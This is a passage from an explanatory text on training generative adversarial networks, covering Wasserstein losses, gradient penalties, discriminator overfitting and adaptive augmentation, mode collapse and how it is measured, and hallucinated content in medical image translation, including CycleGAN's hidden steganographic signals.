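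Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a real discriminator inherits this problem as it improves. If its outputs and slopes together differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than ε, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the generator's images respond to its parameters. With ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about a hundredth of M.

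They also measured the effect by training a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing its generator and training a new discriminator from scratch against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. Its error went to zero even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. After 4,000 steps, the gradient for the generator had shrunk by a factor of 100,000 in the best case.

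A discriminator that is too strong gives the generator no useful gradient to learn from, but it must still be strong enough to measure the difference between the real and generated distributions well. Whoever runs the training has to find this balance by trial and error. The 2014 theorem might suggest training the discriminator as far as possible, because it assumes an optimal discriminator in every cycle, but in practice this can leave the generator unable to improve.

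The non-saturating loss has a different weakness. Its gradient with respect to the image is the discriminator's slope divided by its output, and both numbers are tiny when the discriminator is nearly perfect. A slope of 0.001 divided by an output of 0.001 gives 1, but if the output is 0.00001, the result is 100. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if the errors in the two numbers are independent noise, the gradient has infinite variance. They admit that independence is too strong an assumption. However, except with a DCGAN that had already converged, the gradients in their experiment did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates that used them made the images noticeably worse.

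The theorem guarantees only that a perfect discriminator exists. In an ordinary run, the discriminator takes one or a few steps per cycle while the generator keeps changing, so training may never get close to that perfect discriminator. This helps explain why GANs work at all. The frozen-generator experiment shows what happens when the discriminator has time to catch up with the generator.

One way to keep the discriminator from becoming too strong is to add random noise to both the real and generated images it receives, which spreads out the two distributions so that they overlap. The amount of noise is another setting to choose, and it has to decrease gradually during training so that the generator can match the clean data.

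### A loss that measures distance

When its discriminator is optimal, the original GAN trains its generator to reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions overlap but not how far apart they are. Suppose all the real data sit at the point 0 on a line, and the generator always produces the point d. If d is not 0, the two distributions don't overlap, so the divergence has its maximum value of log 2, or about 0.69, whether d is 100 or 0.001. It drops to 0 only when the points coincide. Its slope is zero everywhere except at that jump, so the gradient gives no direction for moving d towards 0.

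*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed using the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For the two points, it is d, so moving the generated point slightly toward 0 lowers the loss by the same amount at any distance. If half of the generator's output were already at 0 and the other half at 3, the Wasserstein distance would be 1.5.

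Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is impractical for images, but the distance also has a second formula:

W = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

The function f can be any function whose slope stays between −1 and 1. For the two points, with d positive, the best choice is f(x) = −x, which gives 0 − (−d) = d. A neural network called the critic serves as f. It returns an unbounded score instead of a probability, and is trained to make the gap between real and generated scores as large as possible. The generator is trained to raise the scores of its own images. In the two-point example, the critic's slope is −1 at the generated point, so training moves that point toward 0 from any distance.

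The limit on the slope stops the critic from increasing the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. Under this limit, a better critic gives a more reliable gradient, so Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the critic as close to its optimum as possible. They used five critic steps per generator step.

"Wasserstein GAN" limits how steeply the critic's output can change by clipping its weights. After every update, the program sets any weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any weight below −0.01 to −0.01. The paper calls this "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. If the clipping threshold is large, the critic is slow to train because its weights take a long time to reach the threshold. A small threshold can make the gradient vanish again. For example, if each of ten layers halves the signal, about a thousandth of it gets through.

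Even so, the method made training less sensitive to the generator's design. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a standard GAN and a Wasserstein GAN on photographs of bedrooms and judged the results by looking at samples. Both worked with a convolutional generator. When the researchers removed the generator's normalisation layers and gave every layer the same number of filters, the standard GAN failed, but the Wasserstein GAN still produced recognisable images.

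The critic's loss also fell as the images improved, so researchers could use it to help judge whether training was working. For the standard GAN, an estimate of the divergence computed from the discriminator's loss often stayed near 0.69 or rose while the images got better. The scale of the critic's loss depends on the critic's architecture, which makes it hard to compare two systems with different critics. Training sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or with momentum in the critic's updates.

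### Better ways to limit the slope

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that clipping the critic's weights pushed most of them to one end of the allowed range or the other. The clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the structure in two-dimensional test data. In 12-layer networks, gradients exploded or vanished at all three clipping limits tested.

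They replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's slope:

λ × E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10

Each point x̂ lies at a random position on a straight line between a real image and a generated one. A slope of 1.5 at such a point adds a penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, and a slope of 0 adds 10. The target slope is exactly 1 because the optimal critic has that slope along the lines that join generated points to their real counterparts. As the previous section explained, this slope can keep the generator moving after it has matched the data.

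To test reliability, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of depth, width, activation function and normalisation. They trained each combination on small ImageNet pictures, both as a standard GAN and as a Wasserstein GAN with the penalty, and counted a run as a success if its Inception score passed a threshold.

| Inception score required | Only the standard GAN succeeded | Only the penalised Wasserstein GAN succeeded | Both succeeded | Neither succeeded |
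|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |

At a threshold of 5, the penalised version succeeded with 189 of the 200 designs and the standard GAN with 42. The researchers caution that they chose the set to show where their method works, and that it is not a representative sample of useful networks. Their method took more computing time than a DCGAN, and with equivalent architectures its images were about as good as a standard GAN's. Its advantage was mainly that more designs would train at all, which let the researchers look for a better one. The design they found had the best Inception score at the time on CIFAR-10 without labels.

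Text is an especially clear example of why overlap is a bad measure. A program can represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1. A generator with continuous outputs might produce 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 where real text has 1, 0 and 0, so an ordinary discriminator can reject everything that isn't exactly 0 or 1 without learning anything about spelling. Gulrajani and colleagues fed these outputs directly to a critic with the slope penalty, which still gives a gradient toward real text. Their generator learned to write 32-character strings with some of the statistics of English but frequent spelling mistakes. They could not get comparable results with the standard loss, and they said it was unclear whether the method would scale beyond a toy language model.

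*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any input. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by that value. For example, a matrix that multiplied one feature by 4 and another by 1 now multiplies them by 1 and 0.25. If no layer can stretch its input and no activation function has a slope above 1, the slope of the whole discriminator can't exceed 1. This limit holds for every image, whereas the gradient penalty acts only at sampled points. Unlike clipping, spectral normalisation limits the matrix as a whole and lets individual weights differ in size.

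### When the discriminator memorises

A limit on the slope doesn't determine which differences the discriminator uses, so if it has only a thousand real images, it can learn to recognise those thousand. Gulrajani and colleagues trained large Wasserstein GANs on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the critic's losses on the training digits and on held-back digits moved apart, both with clipping and with the gradient penalty. With the penalty, the loss on the training digits slowly rose while the loss on the held-back digits fell. Once the losses move apart, the critic no longer estimates the distance between the true distributions, and its loss doesn't indicate the quality of the images.

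Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, studied the problem by training StyleGAN2 on random subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. In every run, FID fell at first and later began to rise, and the rise started earlier when there were fewer training images.

The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart as it grew more confident. Its scores for real faces held back from training moved toward its scores for generated faces, so it was treating unfamiliar real photographs as generated. Its feedback to the generator also got worse. The discriminator came to rely on a few features, so the generator could get everything else about an image wrong without being penalised.

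Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two measures of overfitting. Both are about 0 when there is none and 1 when it is complete:

r_v = (E[D_train] − E[D_validation]) / (E[D_train] − E[D_generated])

r_t = E[sign(D_train)]

Here D is the discriminator's raw score, which is positive when it classifies an image as real. If the average score is 2 for training images, −1 for held-back images and −2 for generated ones, r_v is 3/4, because the held-back average lies three quarters of the way from the training average to the generated one. The other measure, r_t, needs no held-back images, which helps when there are few to spare. It is the share of training images with a positive score minus the share with a negative one, so it equals 0.6 when 80% of them have a positive score and the rest a negative one.

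Karras and colleagues found that a smaller discriminator, which should memorise less, generally gave worse results and still overfitted. They also tuned several established methods for comparison, including the Wasserstein gradient penalty, spectral normalisation and a form of dropout, but none worked nearly as well as the remedy they proposed. Methods designed for an overconfident discriminator therefore don't necessarily help with one that memorises.

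### Altering the images without teaching the alterations

Data augmentation is the usual remedy when a classifier has few training images, but in a GAN the generator would learn to produce the alterations, so a generator trained on rotated faces makes rotated faces. Karras and colleagues say that such alterations "leak".

An earlier method, a form of consistency training, was meant to avoid leaks by training the discriminator to give an image and its altered copy the same score. But a discriminator that ignores a shift of a few pixels can't penalise the generator for shifting its images. When Karras and colleagues tested this method with small shifts, the generated faces were shifted by varying amounts, so the average of 10,000 of them was clearly blurred.

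"Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data" describes a method that alters every real and generated image before the discriminator sees it, whether the discriminator or the generator is being trained. The generator then has to produce images that match the real ones after alteration. Whether this forces the unaltered images to match depends on whether the alteration destroys information about the collection as a whole. Turning 90% of the images black preserves that information, because the remaining images still show what the collection looks like. Rotating every image by a random multiple of 90 degrees destroys some of it, because a collection of upright faces then looks the same as a collection of sideways ones.

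Suppose a program rotates every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with equal probability, before passing it to the discriminator. Each position gets 25% of the images whatever the generator does, so the discriminator can't detect a generator that makes sideways faces. Skipping the rotation some of the time solves this. If the program rotates an image with a probability of 0.8, then 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 40% of upright real faces stay upright, and 20% end up in each other position. If the generator made only faces turned 90 degrees, 40% would still be at 90 degrees after this step and 20% would be upright, so the discriminator could detect the difference.

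In experiments, generated faces always had the correct orientation when the probability of rotation stayed below about 0.85. When it was close to 1, the generator picked an orientation at random. At probabilities in between, it sometimes started with a wrong orientation and later shifted partly towards the correct one. Karras and colleagues concluded that leaks are unlikely below 0.8.

The best probability depends on how much data there is. With 2,000 faces strong alteration worked best, with 10,000 it helped less, and with 140,000 (the full collection plus mirror images) every kind of alteration did harm. Karras and colleagues therefore let the program adjust the probability during training, which they call adaptive discriminator augmentation:

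1. The probability p starts at 0 and applies separately to each possible alteration, such as a flip, a rotation, a change of scale or a change of colour.
2. After every four batches, or 256 images, the program computes r_t.
3. If r_t is above 0.6, the program raises p by a small fixed amount. If it is below, the program lowers p, but never below 0.

Even a small p changes most images because the final version uses 12 alterations. At p = 0.2, only about 7% of images reach the discriminator unaltered. The adaptive schedule worked better than the best fixed value of p, which tended to be too strong at the start of training and too weak at the end.

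### How few images are enough

StyleGAN2 without augmentation generally produced poor, repetitive images when trained on fewer than 30,000 of the face photographs. With adaptive augmentation, it still produced reasonable images when trained on 5,000, and it often needed only a tenth as much data to match the results of the unaugmented system.

The next table shows results for models trained from scratch on collections that are small to begin with. Kernel inception distance (KID) is a score like FID, but without the bias FID has when there are few real images. Lower is better for both.

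| Collection | Training images | FID without | FID with | KID × 1,000 without | KID × 1,000 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 3.48 | 3.05 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.13 | 3.55 | 1.54 | 0.66 |

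Results depend on more than the number of images. The three animal collections are nearly the same size, yet without augmentation the FID for dogs was more than five times that for wild animals. Even CIFAR-10's 50,000 images turned out to be limited data, since augmentation lowered the FID from 8.32 to 5.33 in training without labels.

The tissue images come closest to the situation of a hospital with few scans of a rare disease. Karras and colleagues had only 162 images, which they cut into 1,944 partly overlapping pieces. Starting from a generator already trained on face photographs lowered the KID for the museum faces from 2.41 to 0.81, but raised it for the tissue images from 2.88 to 3.36. In other tests, the variety of the images used for the earlier training seemed to matter more than their subject. For example, a generator trained on pictures of dogs was as good a starting point for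 human faces as one trained on other human faces.

The 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* repeats the finding that overfitting no longer occurred even on small datasets, but Karras and colleagues' own results with 2,000 faces are less clear. By the end of training, the program was altering almost every image, well above the safe limit of p = 0.8, and FID had begun to worsen once p passed about 0.5. They took this as a sign that the alterations were too weak for so little data, and advise collecting more images before relying on augmentation.

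### Whether the generator copies its training images

When a discriminator memorises its training images, the generator doesn't necessarily reproduce them. The generator never receives a real image directly, and the runs without augmentation usually produced bad images rather than copies. But the training objective doesn't penalise copying. If 1,000 photographs are treated as all of the real data, a generator that matches the data perfectly will produce exactly those photographs.

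FID can't establish whether a generator trained on a small collection has copied its training images. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that returns random training images, measured against the full set of real faces. With 1,000 training images, their actual generator had the same FID as the hypothetical copier, and they concluded that FID can no longer distinguish the two at that size. A generator that had learned about faces in general could have scored the same, so the result isn't evidence that theirs had copied.

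The small collections in the table have no images outside the training set, so FID compares the generated images with the training images themselves. A generator that copied all the training images equally often would have an FID close to 0, better than any result listed. KID corrects for the number of images but uses the same comparison images, so copying would also produce a good KID. A hospital that wanted to publish artificial scans instead of its patients' real ones would have to search the training set for near matches to each generated scan.

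## Generators that produce only part of the data

Many generators produce only part of the variety in the real data, a failure called mode collapse. A mode is a peak in a distribution, or loosely a cluster of similar examples, such as all the 7s in a collection of handwritten digits. A generator that draws nothing but 7s has collapsed, even if nobody can tell its 7s from real ones. Its output would also be poor training data, because a classifier trained on it would never see the other digits.

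### How the outputs end up in one place

Suppose the real data are points on a plane, in eight tight clusters that sit evenly around a circle. The generator should put an eighth of its points in each cluster. An ordinary discriminator scores each point separately, and training can then go as follows:

1. The discriminator happens to give its highest scores near one cluster, say the one at the top.
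2. Each generated point moves in the direction that raises its own score. That direction doesn't depend on where the other generated points are, so they all head for the top cluster.
3. The discriminator catches up. If the generator now matches the top cluster exactly and ignores the rest, the best possible discriminator returns (1/8) / (1/8 + 1), or 0.11, for points in that cluster and 1 for points in the other seven.
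4. The generated points now lie so close together that they all get nearly the same gradient. They move as a group to another cluster, and the cycle starts again.

Salimans and colleagues described this mechanism in 2016 and pointed out that gradient descent can't separate outputs that have become identical. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues trained a small GAN on such a ring and saw the cycle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster without settling, and never gave substantial probability to more than one at a time.

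The original objective penalises this behaviour if the discriminator is always optimal. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real data is 0.50 for a generator that covers one of the eight clusters, 0.38 for one that covers two, and 0 for one that covers all eight equally. But each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, which favours a single output, as in the earlier example with outcomes A and B. Metz and colleagues therefore describe every ordinary generator step as a partial collapse toward one point.

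### Lost clusters, lost variety and model collapse

A generator can miss whole clusters of the data, or it can reach every cluster but produce nearly identical points within each. Counting the clusters it reaches detects only the first failure. Metz and colleagues tested for the second with handwritten digits, each in a single random colour, and compared the colours of the generated digits with those in the data. They report that the missing colours were almost impossible to notice by looking at samples.

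Some researchers also use "mode collapse" to mean that a generator maps very different random inputs to the same output. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, distinguish this from the loss of clusters and note that either can occur without the other. For example, a generator that ignored the sign of its random input would give the same picture for 2 and −2, but its pictures could still have exactly the right distribution.

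Model collapse, unlike mode collapse, comes from training on generated data and doesn't require a discriminator. When each model is trained partly on the previous model's output, rare examples tend to disappear over the generations. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied this with small pictures of clothing and a generator related to diffusion models. Each round used a mixture of fresh real examples and output from the previous round, some of it altered by noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had scattered the typical bags and also caused the classifier to label other items as bags, so the category's total hid the loss. Language models that write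 their own training tasks can lose variety too.

### Letting the discriminator compare samples

If the trouble is that the discriminator scores each sample separately, one can show it several at once. Minibatch discrimination, which Salimans and colleagues introduced, gives the discriminator a measure of how close each image is to the others in its batch. A learned set of weights turns the features of image i into several short lists of numbers, M(i, 1), M(i, 2) and so on. For each list b, the program calculates

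o(i, b) = sum over the other images j of exp(−‖M(i, b) − M(j, b)‖₁)

and adds the results to the image's ordinary features. Each term is 1 for an identical image and close to 0 for a very different one. If a list holds a single number, and three images have the values 0, 0.1 and 3, the first image gets 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. If all three had the value 0, it would get 2. The discriminator still classifies one image at a time, but it can now learn that an image with many near-copies in its batch is probably artificial. The gradient then gives the generator a reason to spread its outputs apart.

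PacGAN is simpler. Its discriminator receives m images joined together, either all real or all generated, and classifies them as a group. Lin and colleagues enlarged only the input layer and left the rest of the network and its settings unchanged. On one image task, packing four images added about 14,000 parameters to a discriminator with 4.3 million.

Packs make missing clusters easier to detect than unevenly covered ones. The table compares two faulty generators on the ring by the accuracy of the best possible discriminator when half of the packs are real. Generator A leaves out two clusters and covers the other six equally. Generator B covers all eight but puts three times as many points in four of them as in the other four.

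| Points per pack | Accuracy against A, which misses two clusters | Accuracy against B, which covers all unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 71.3% |

When the discriminator sees single points, it can detect A no more easily than B. When it sees packs of four, nearly 70% of the real ones contain at least one point from a cluster that A never produces, so those packs must be real. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that packing penalises generators more heavily when they miss part of the data.

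### Training the generator on the discriminator's response

Metz and colleagues changed the generator's update instead. Write f(G, D) for the value of the original game. Before each generator step, the program makes a copy of the discriminator and trains it for K steps against the current generator. The generator then lowers

f_K(G, D) = f(G, D_K)

where D_K is the copy after K steps. Because D_K depends on G, the program traces the gradient back through all K discriminator updates as well. The real discriminator takes only its usual single step. With K = 0 this is ordinary GAN training, and as K grows it approaches training against an optimal discriminator.

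The generator's gradient has two parts. The first treats the trained copy of the discriminator as fixed, and is the gradient the generator would get if the discriminator took extra steps before each generator step. The second measures how the discriminator's response would change if the generator changed. If the generator concentrated its outputs at one point, the discriminator would lower its score there. The second part accounts for this drop, which discourages the generator from concentrating its outputs.

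The game xy from the discussion of non-convergence shows what the second part adds. With a step of 0.1, the copy of y moves to y + 0.1x, so the first player now lowers x(y + 0.1x) = xy + 0.1x². The slope is y + 0.2x, and the update becomes

x ← x − 0.1(y + 0.2x)

The second player's update doesn't change. In the long run, the players' distance from the equilibrium now shrinks by about half a percent per step instead of growing by that much. If the program held the copy fixed, the slope would be only y + 0.1x, and the players would keep circling at about the same distance.

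On the ring, a generator trained with ten unrolled steps soon spread over all eight clusters and settled there. The main drawback is that computation rises in proportion to the number of unrolled steps, and using only a few doesn't always help. On the coloured digits, with the largest networks tested, the divergence between real and generated colours was 0.034 without unrolling, 0.050 with one step and 0.025 with ten. Metz and colleagues suspect that the single step introduced oscillations.

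### Results on a thousand known modes

Most image collections have no agreed list of modes. Stacked MNIST avoids this problem by putting one random handwritten digit in each of a picture's red, green and blue channels, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations. Researchers generate about 26,000 pictures, run a digit classifier on each channel and count the combinations that appear. Lin and colleagues compared all three remedies in three settings.

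| Method | Full-size networks | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 78.9 | 78.5 | 487.7 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 24.5 | 264.1 | 837.1 |
| Unrolled GAN | 48.7 | 327.2 | 817.4 |
| PacGAN, packs of two | 1,000 | 484.5 | 840.7 |
| PacGAN, packs of four | 1,000 | 667.4 | 820.2 |

PacGAN has a clear lead in the first two settings and none in the third. The comparison with unrolling is uneven because Lin and colleagues copied the unrolling figures from earlier papers. Those in the last two columns come from Metz and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues report that their own runs there were five times as long. Minibatch discrimination was erratic. It did worse than no remedy in the first setting, where it needed 48 million discriminator parameters, and on the ring. There it found 4.3 of the eight clusters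 on average, compared with 6.3 for the plain GAN and 7.9 for PacGAN with packs of two. On a grid of 25 clusters it found 23.8, as many as PacGAN with packs of two.

The plain GAN's results varied about as much as those of the remedies. Metz and colleagues found that reasonably large networks produced all 1,000 combinations without any remedy, so they had to shrink the networks to study missing combinations. The number of combinations produced on Stacked MNIST therefore depends on the size and design of the networks as well as the training method.

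The count can also overstate a generator's coverage, because a combination that appears once in 26,000 pictures counts as much as one that appears 26 times, the number expected if all 1,000 were equally common. Researchers also report the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the generated combinations and an even spread, which is 0 when all 1,000 are equally common. The best current GAN result comes from R3GAN, a 2025 system for which Huang and colleagues report all 1,000 combinations and a divergence of only 0.029. With an earlier, smaller network and both gradient penalties, training with the ordinary GAN loss gave 693 combinations, while training with the loss that compares real and generated images in pairs gave all 1,000.

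They attribute the difference to the shape of the discriminator's boundary. An ordinary discriminator may separate all real images from all generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator can then get its outputs classified as real by moving them just past that boundary wherever is easiest. Scoring each generated image relative to a real one keeps a boundary near every real image.

Several other methods also reach 1,000, so the count no longer distinguishes between the best systems. Published figures for the same method also sometimes disagree. The comparison by Huang and colleagues lists PacGAN at 992 combinations with a divergence of 0.28, whereas PacGAN's own paper reports 1,000 and 0.06.

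### Looking for duplicates

For real photographs, where nobody can list the modes, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed a test in 2017 based on the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about one half, although there are 365 possible days. The same reasoning works in reverse. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the probability that a batch of s contains no duplicate is about

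exp(−s(s − 1) / 2N)

Suppose half of all batches of 400 images contain a duplicate. Setting the expression to one half gives N = 400 × 399 / (2 log 2), or about 115,000. The generator would have no more variety than a collection of 115,000 images, even though it accepts practically unlimited random inputs.

In practice, a program finds the most similar pairs in each batch, and people decide whether any are duplicates. Lin and colleagues did this for generated celebrity faces, using three judges and 20 batches of 1,024 faces for each generator. For one discriminator size, 86% of the plain GAN's batches contained a near-duplicate, which corresponds to about 270,000 equally likely faces, compared with 200,000 in the training set. No batch from the packed version of the same GAN contained a near-duplicate. With other discriminator sizes, duplicates appeared in 42% to 100% of the plain GAN's batches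 and 0% to 33% of the packed version's.

The estimate of N assumes that all outputs are equally likely. If one particular face made up 0.42% of the output and no other face ever recurred, half of the batches of 400 would contain a duplicate. So duplicates show that the output is either limited or concentrated, but not which. A lack of duplicates shows even less about coverage, because a generator could produce endless different faces without ever producing one over 60.

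### Finding out what is missing

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau and colleagues, 2019) looked directly for missing content by running a segmentation network over real and generated pictures and comparing how much of each kind of object it found. In pictures of churches, the generator left out people, cars and fences. The researchers also tried to make the generator reproduce particular photographs, and the reconstructions lacked the same kinds of object. This method needs no list of modes, but it can only find omissions that the segmentation network can label.

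Metz and colleagues had earlier used reconstruction on CIFAR-10. They took 1,280 training images and, for each of four versions of the same GAN, searched for the random input whose output came closest to each image. Samples from all four versions looked about equally good, but the one with ten unrolled steps gave the best match for 61% of the images, and the ordinary one for fewer than 1%.

Judging generators by looking at their samples can favour a collapsed one. Metz and colleagues point out that common modes are by definition more typical, and that a generator covering fewer modes can use more of its capacity on each. A rare group is also easy to overlook. If 2% of the people in a collection belong to some group, a sheet of 64 faces from a perfect generator would include nobody from that group 27% of the time.

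The objective penalises the generator only slightly for leaving out such a group. A generator that did so and matched everything else would have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.007 from the data, about 1% of the maximum. Some evidence suggests that GANs under-represent people who are scarce in the data. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain and colleagues, 2020) trained GANs on headshots of engineering professors, a collection skewed by gender and skin tone, and found that the generated faces were even more skewed. Faces from the minority groups appeared less often and looked worse. Retraining on generated data can make this worse. Zhang, Du and Luhan cite earlier work in which such feedback loops disproportionately harmed the representation of minority groups.

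### What the standard scores overlook

The Inception score should, in principle, reward variety. Its formula is

exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

where p(y|x) is the classifier's set of probabilities for one image and p(y) is their average over all the generated images. But a generator that knew one perfect picture for each of ten categories, and produced those ten pictures forever, would score 10, the highest possible score with ten categories. The formula has no term for variety within a category.

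FID summarises each collection, real and generated, by only two things, the average μ of its features and their covariance Σ (how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together):

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. On the ring, a generator that covered every second cluster and missed the other four would have the same average and covariance as the real data, so the formula applied to the points themselves would give a distance of exactly 0. An exact match is unlikely with the many features of real images, but different kinds of error can still add up to the same total.

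Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Pass Is Not Enough* that a few sharp, nearly identical images can get a better (lower) FID than a faithful sample of the whole collection. They recommend also reporting precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. On CIFAR-10, the GAN StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 1.86 and the diffusion model EDM had 1.96. Their precision was almost the same, but recall was 0.467 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.618 for EDM, so choosing by FID would favour the generator that covers less of the data. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator also contains a classifier trained on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this lowers FID, which relies on a similar classifier, without making the images look better to people.

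Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues propose their own method, which trains a generator to place an output near every training image. It reached a recall of 0.773, the highest in their comparison. They calculated recall against the same training images, so the score partly measures what the method trains the generator to do.

### Concentrated samples after stable training

Recall can also mislead. The usual procedure draws a sphere around each generated image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour in feature space, and counts the real images that fall inside any sphere. An isolated image gets a very large sphere, so a few of them can make a generator appear to cover much of the data even when most of its output is concentrated in a small part. Coverage, a newer score, instead uses spheres around the real images and counts how many contain at least one generated image.

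*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) used both scores on points spread evenly around a circle to test whether the gradient penalties that stabilise training also restore variety.

| Method | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.754 | 0.336 |
| With the R₁ gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.372 |
| With pairing | 0.962 | 0.851 |
| With both | 0.944 | 0.841 |

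With the gradient penalty, recall rose to nearly 0.95, but most of the generated points still crowded into narrow arcs. Replacing the ordinary loss with the paired loss that R3GAN uses didn't prevent the crowding either. The researchers' remedy, called pairing, adds a network that must identify which random input in the batch produced each generated image. The network can't do this when different inputs give the same image, so the training penalises the generator in those cases. Because pairing constrains the mapping from inputs to images, it could also penalise harmless repetition, such as when 2 and −2 give the same picture.

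The effect was smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, pairing raised StyleGAN2's coverage from 0.637 to 0.731 and left recall almost unchanged. With adaptive augmentation, which is common practice, coverage was 0.780 without pairing and 0.784 with it. Lin, Huang and Liu interpret this to mean that augmentation hides the collapse without removing it. Their figures are equally consistent with augmentation having mostly solved the problem on this dataset, since no score in the paper detects any remaining collapse.

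One-step generators made by distillation face a similar risk. Distillation trains a new network to produce in one pass what an existing diffusion model produces in many, and Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite two studies in which variety fell as the number of passes shrank. Masked diffusion models, which build a picture by filling in blank pieces, are hard to distill into one step because they start from an entirely blank picture, which gives a one-step generator little randomness to turn into different pictures. *Soft-Di[M]O* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a distillation method that uses a more varied starting sequence to prevent collapse, and adds adversarial training as a refinement. Its generator reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, but FID alone can't show how much of the original model's variety the generator kept.

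## Outputs that pass the discriminator and mislead people

A generator can train stably, cover all of the real data and still mislead people, because the discriminator only checks whether an image looks typical. That is enough for a picture of an imaginary person, but when the generator's input is a patient's scan and a doctor will read the output, the output has to be true of that patient.

Researchers call plausible but false content a hallucination. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, contrast hallucinations with familiar scanner errors such as streaks, which radiologists recognise. An invented loop of bowel looks like anatomy, and a radiologist may be unable to tell that it is false without a second, reliable image of the same patient.

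### The right number of tumours in the wrong patients

Suppose a hospital wants to turn one type of brain scan into another and trains a GAN on unmatched collections of the two types. Half of the scans in each collection show a tumour. The table compares three possible translators on 100 new patients, 50 of whom have tumours. All three produce perfectly realistic scans.

| Translator | Tumours drawn for the 50 patients who have one | Tumours drawn for the 50 healthy patients | Outputs with a tumour | Patients shown correctly |
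|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100 |
| Draws tumours at random | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| Swaps healthy and diseased | 0 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

The discriminator receives each output without the scan it came from. In every row, half of the outputs show a tumour, just as in the real collection, so the best possible discriminator returns 0.5 for all three translators. The adversarial loss can't distinguish the first translator from the last, which gets every patient wrong.

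CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss doesn't rule out the swap either, because a second network can swap healthy and diseased back and restore every original scan. The loss should rule out the random translator, because a random tumour contains no information about the patient. But the second network could still restore the scan if the output carried the missing information in some other form.

### Details restored from a plain grey roof

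In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found that a generated image can contain details of the original that people don't see. They trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network learned to turn photographs into maps, and the other learned to turn maps into photographs. They then gave the first network a new photograph and passed the resulting map to the second. The restored photograph was nearly identical to the original. It had the same pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked solid grey in the map.

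The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with CycleGANs trained on other data. The visible map can't explain it, because photographs with different roof colours or trees can all correspond to one map. Chu and colleagues therefore suspected that the map contained a faint signal that the second network could read. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.)

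Amplifying the local contrast revealed fine texture in regions of the generated map that had looked empty, unlike in a real map treated the same way. Adding random noise to the maps changed the restored photographs. The change, averaged over 50 photographs, was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which a viewer would not notice. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the restoration. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so most of the information lay in very fine variation and not in the roads and blocks that people see.

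In another test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, recorded how this changed the generated map, and repeated the edit with the tree in a different place. When they added both changes to the original map, the photograph restored from it contained both trees. The changes were partly specific to that picture, since adding one of them to a different map didn't reliably produce a tree.

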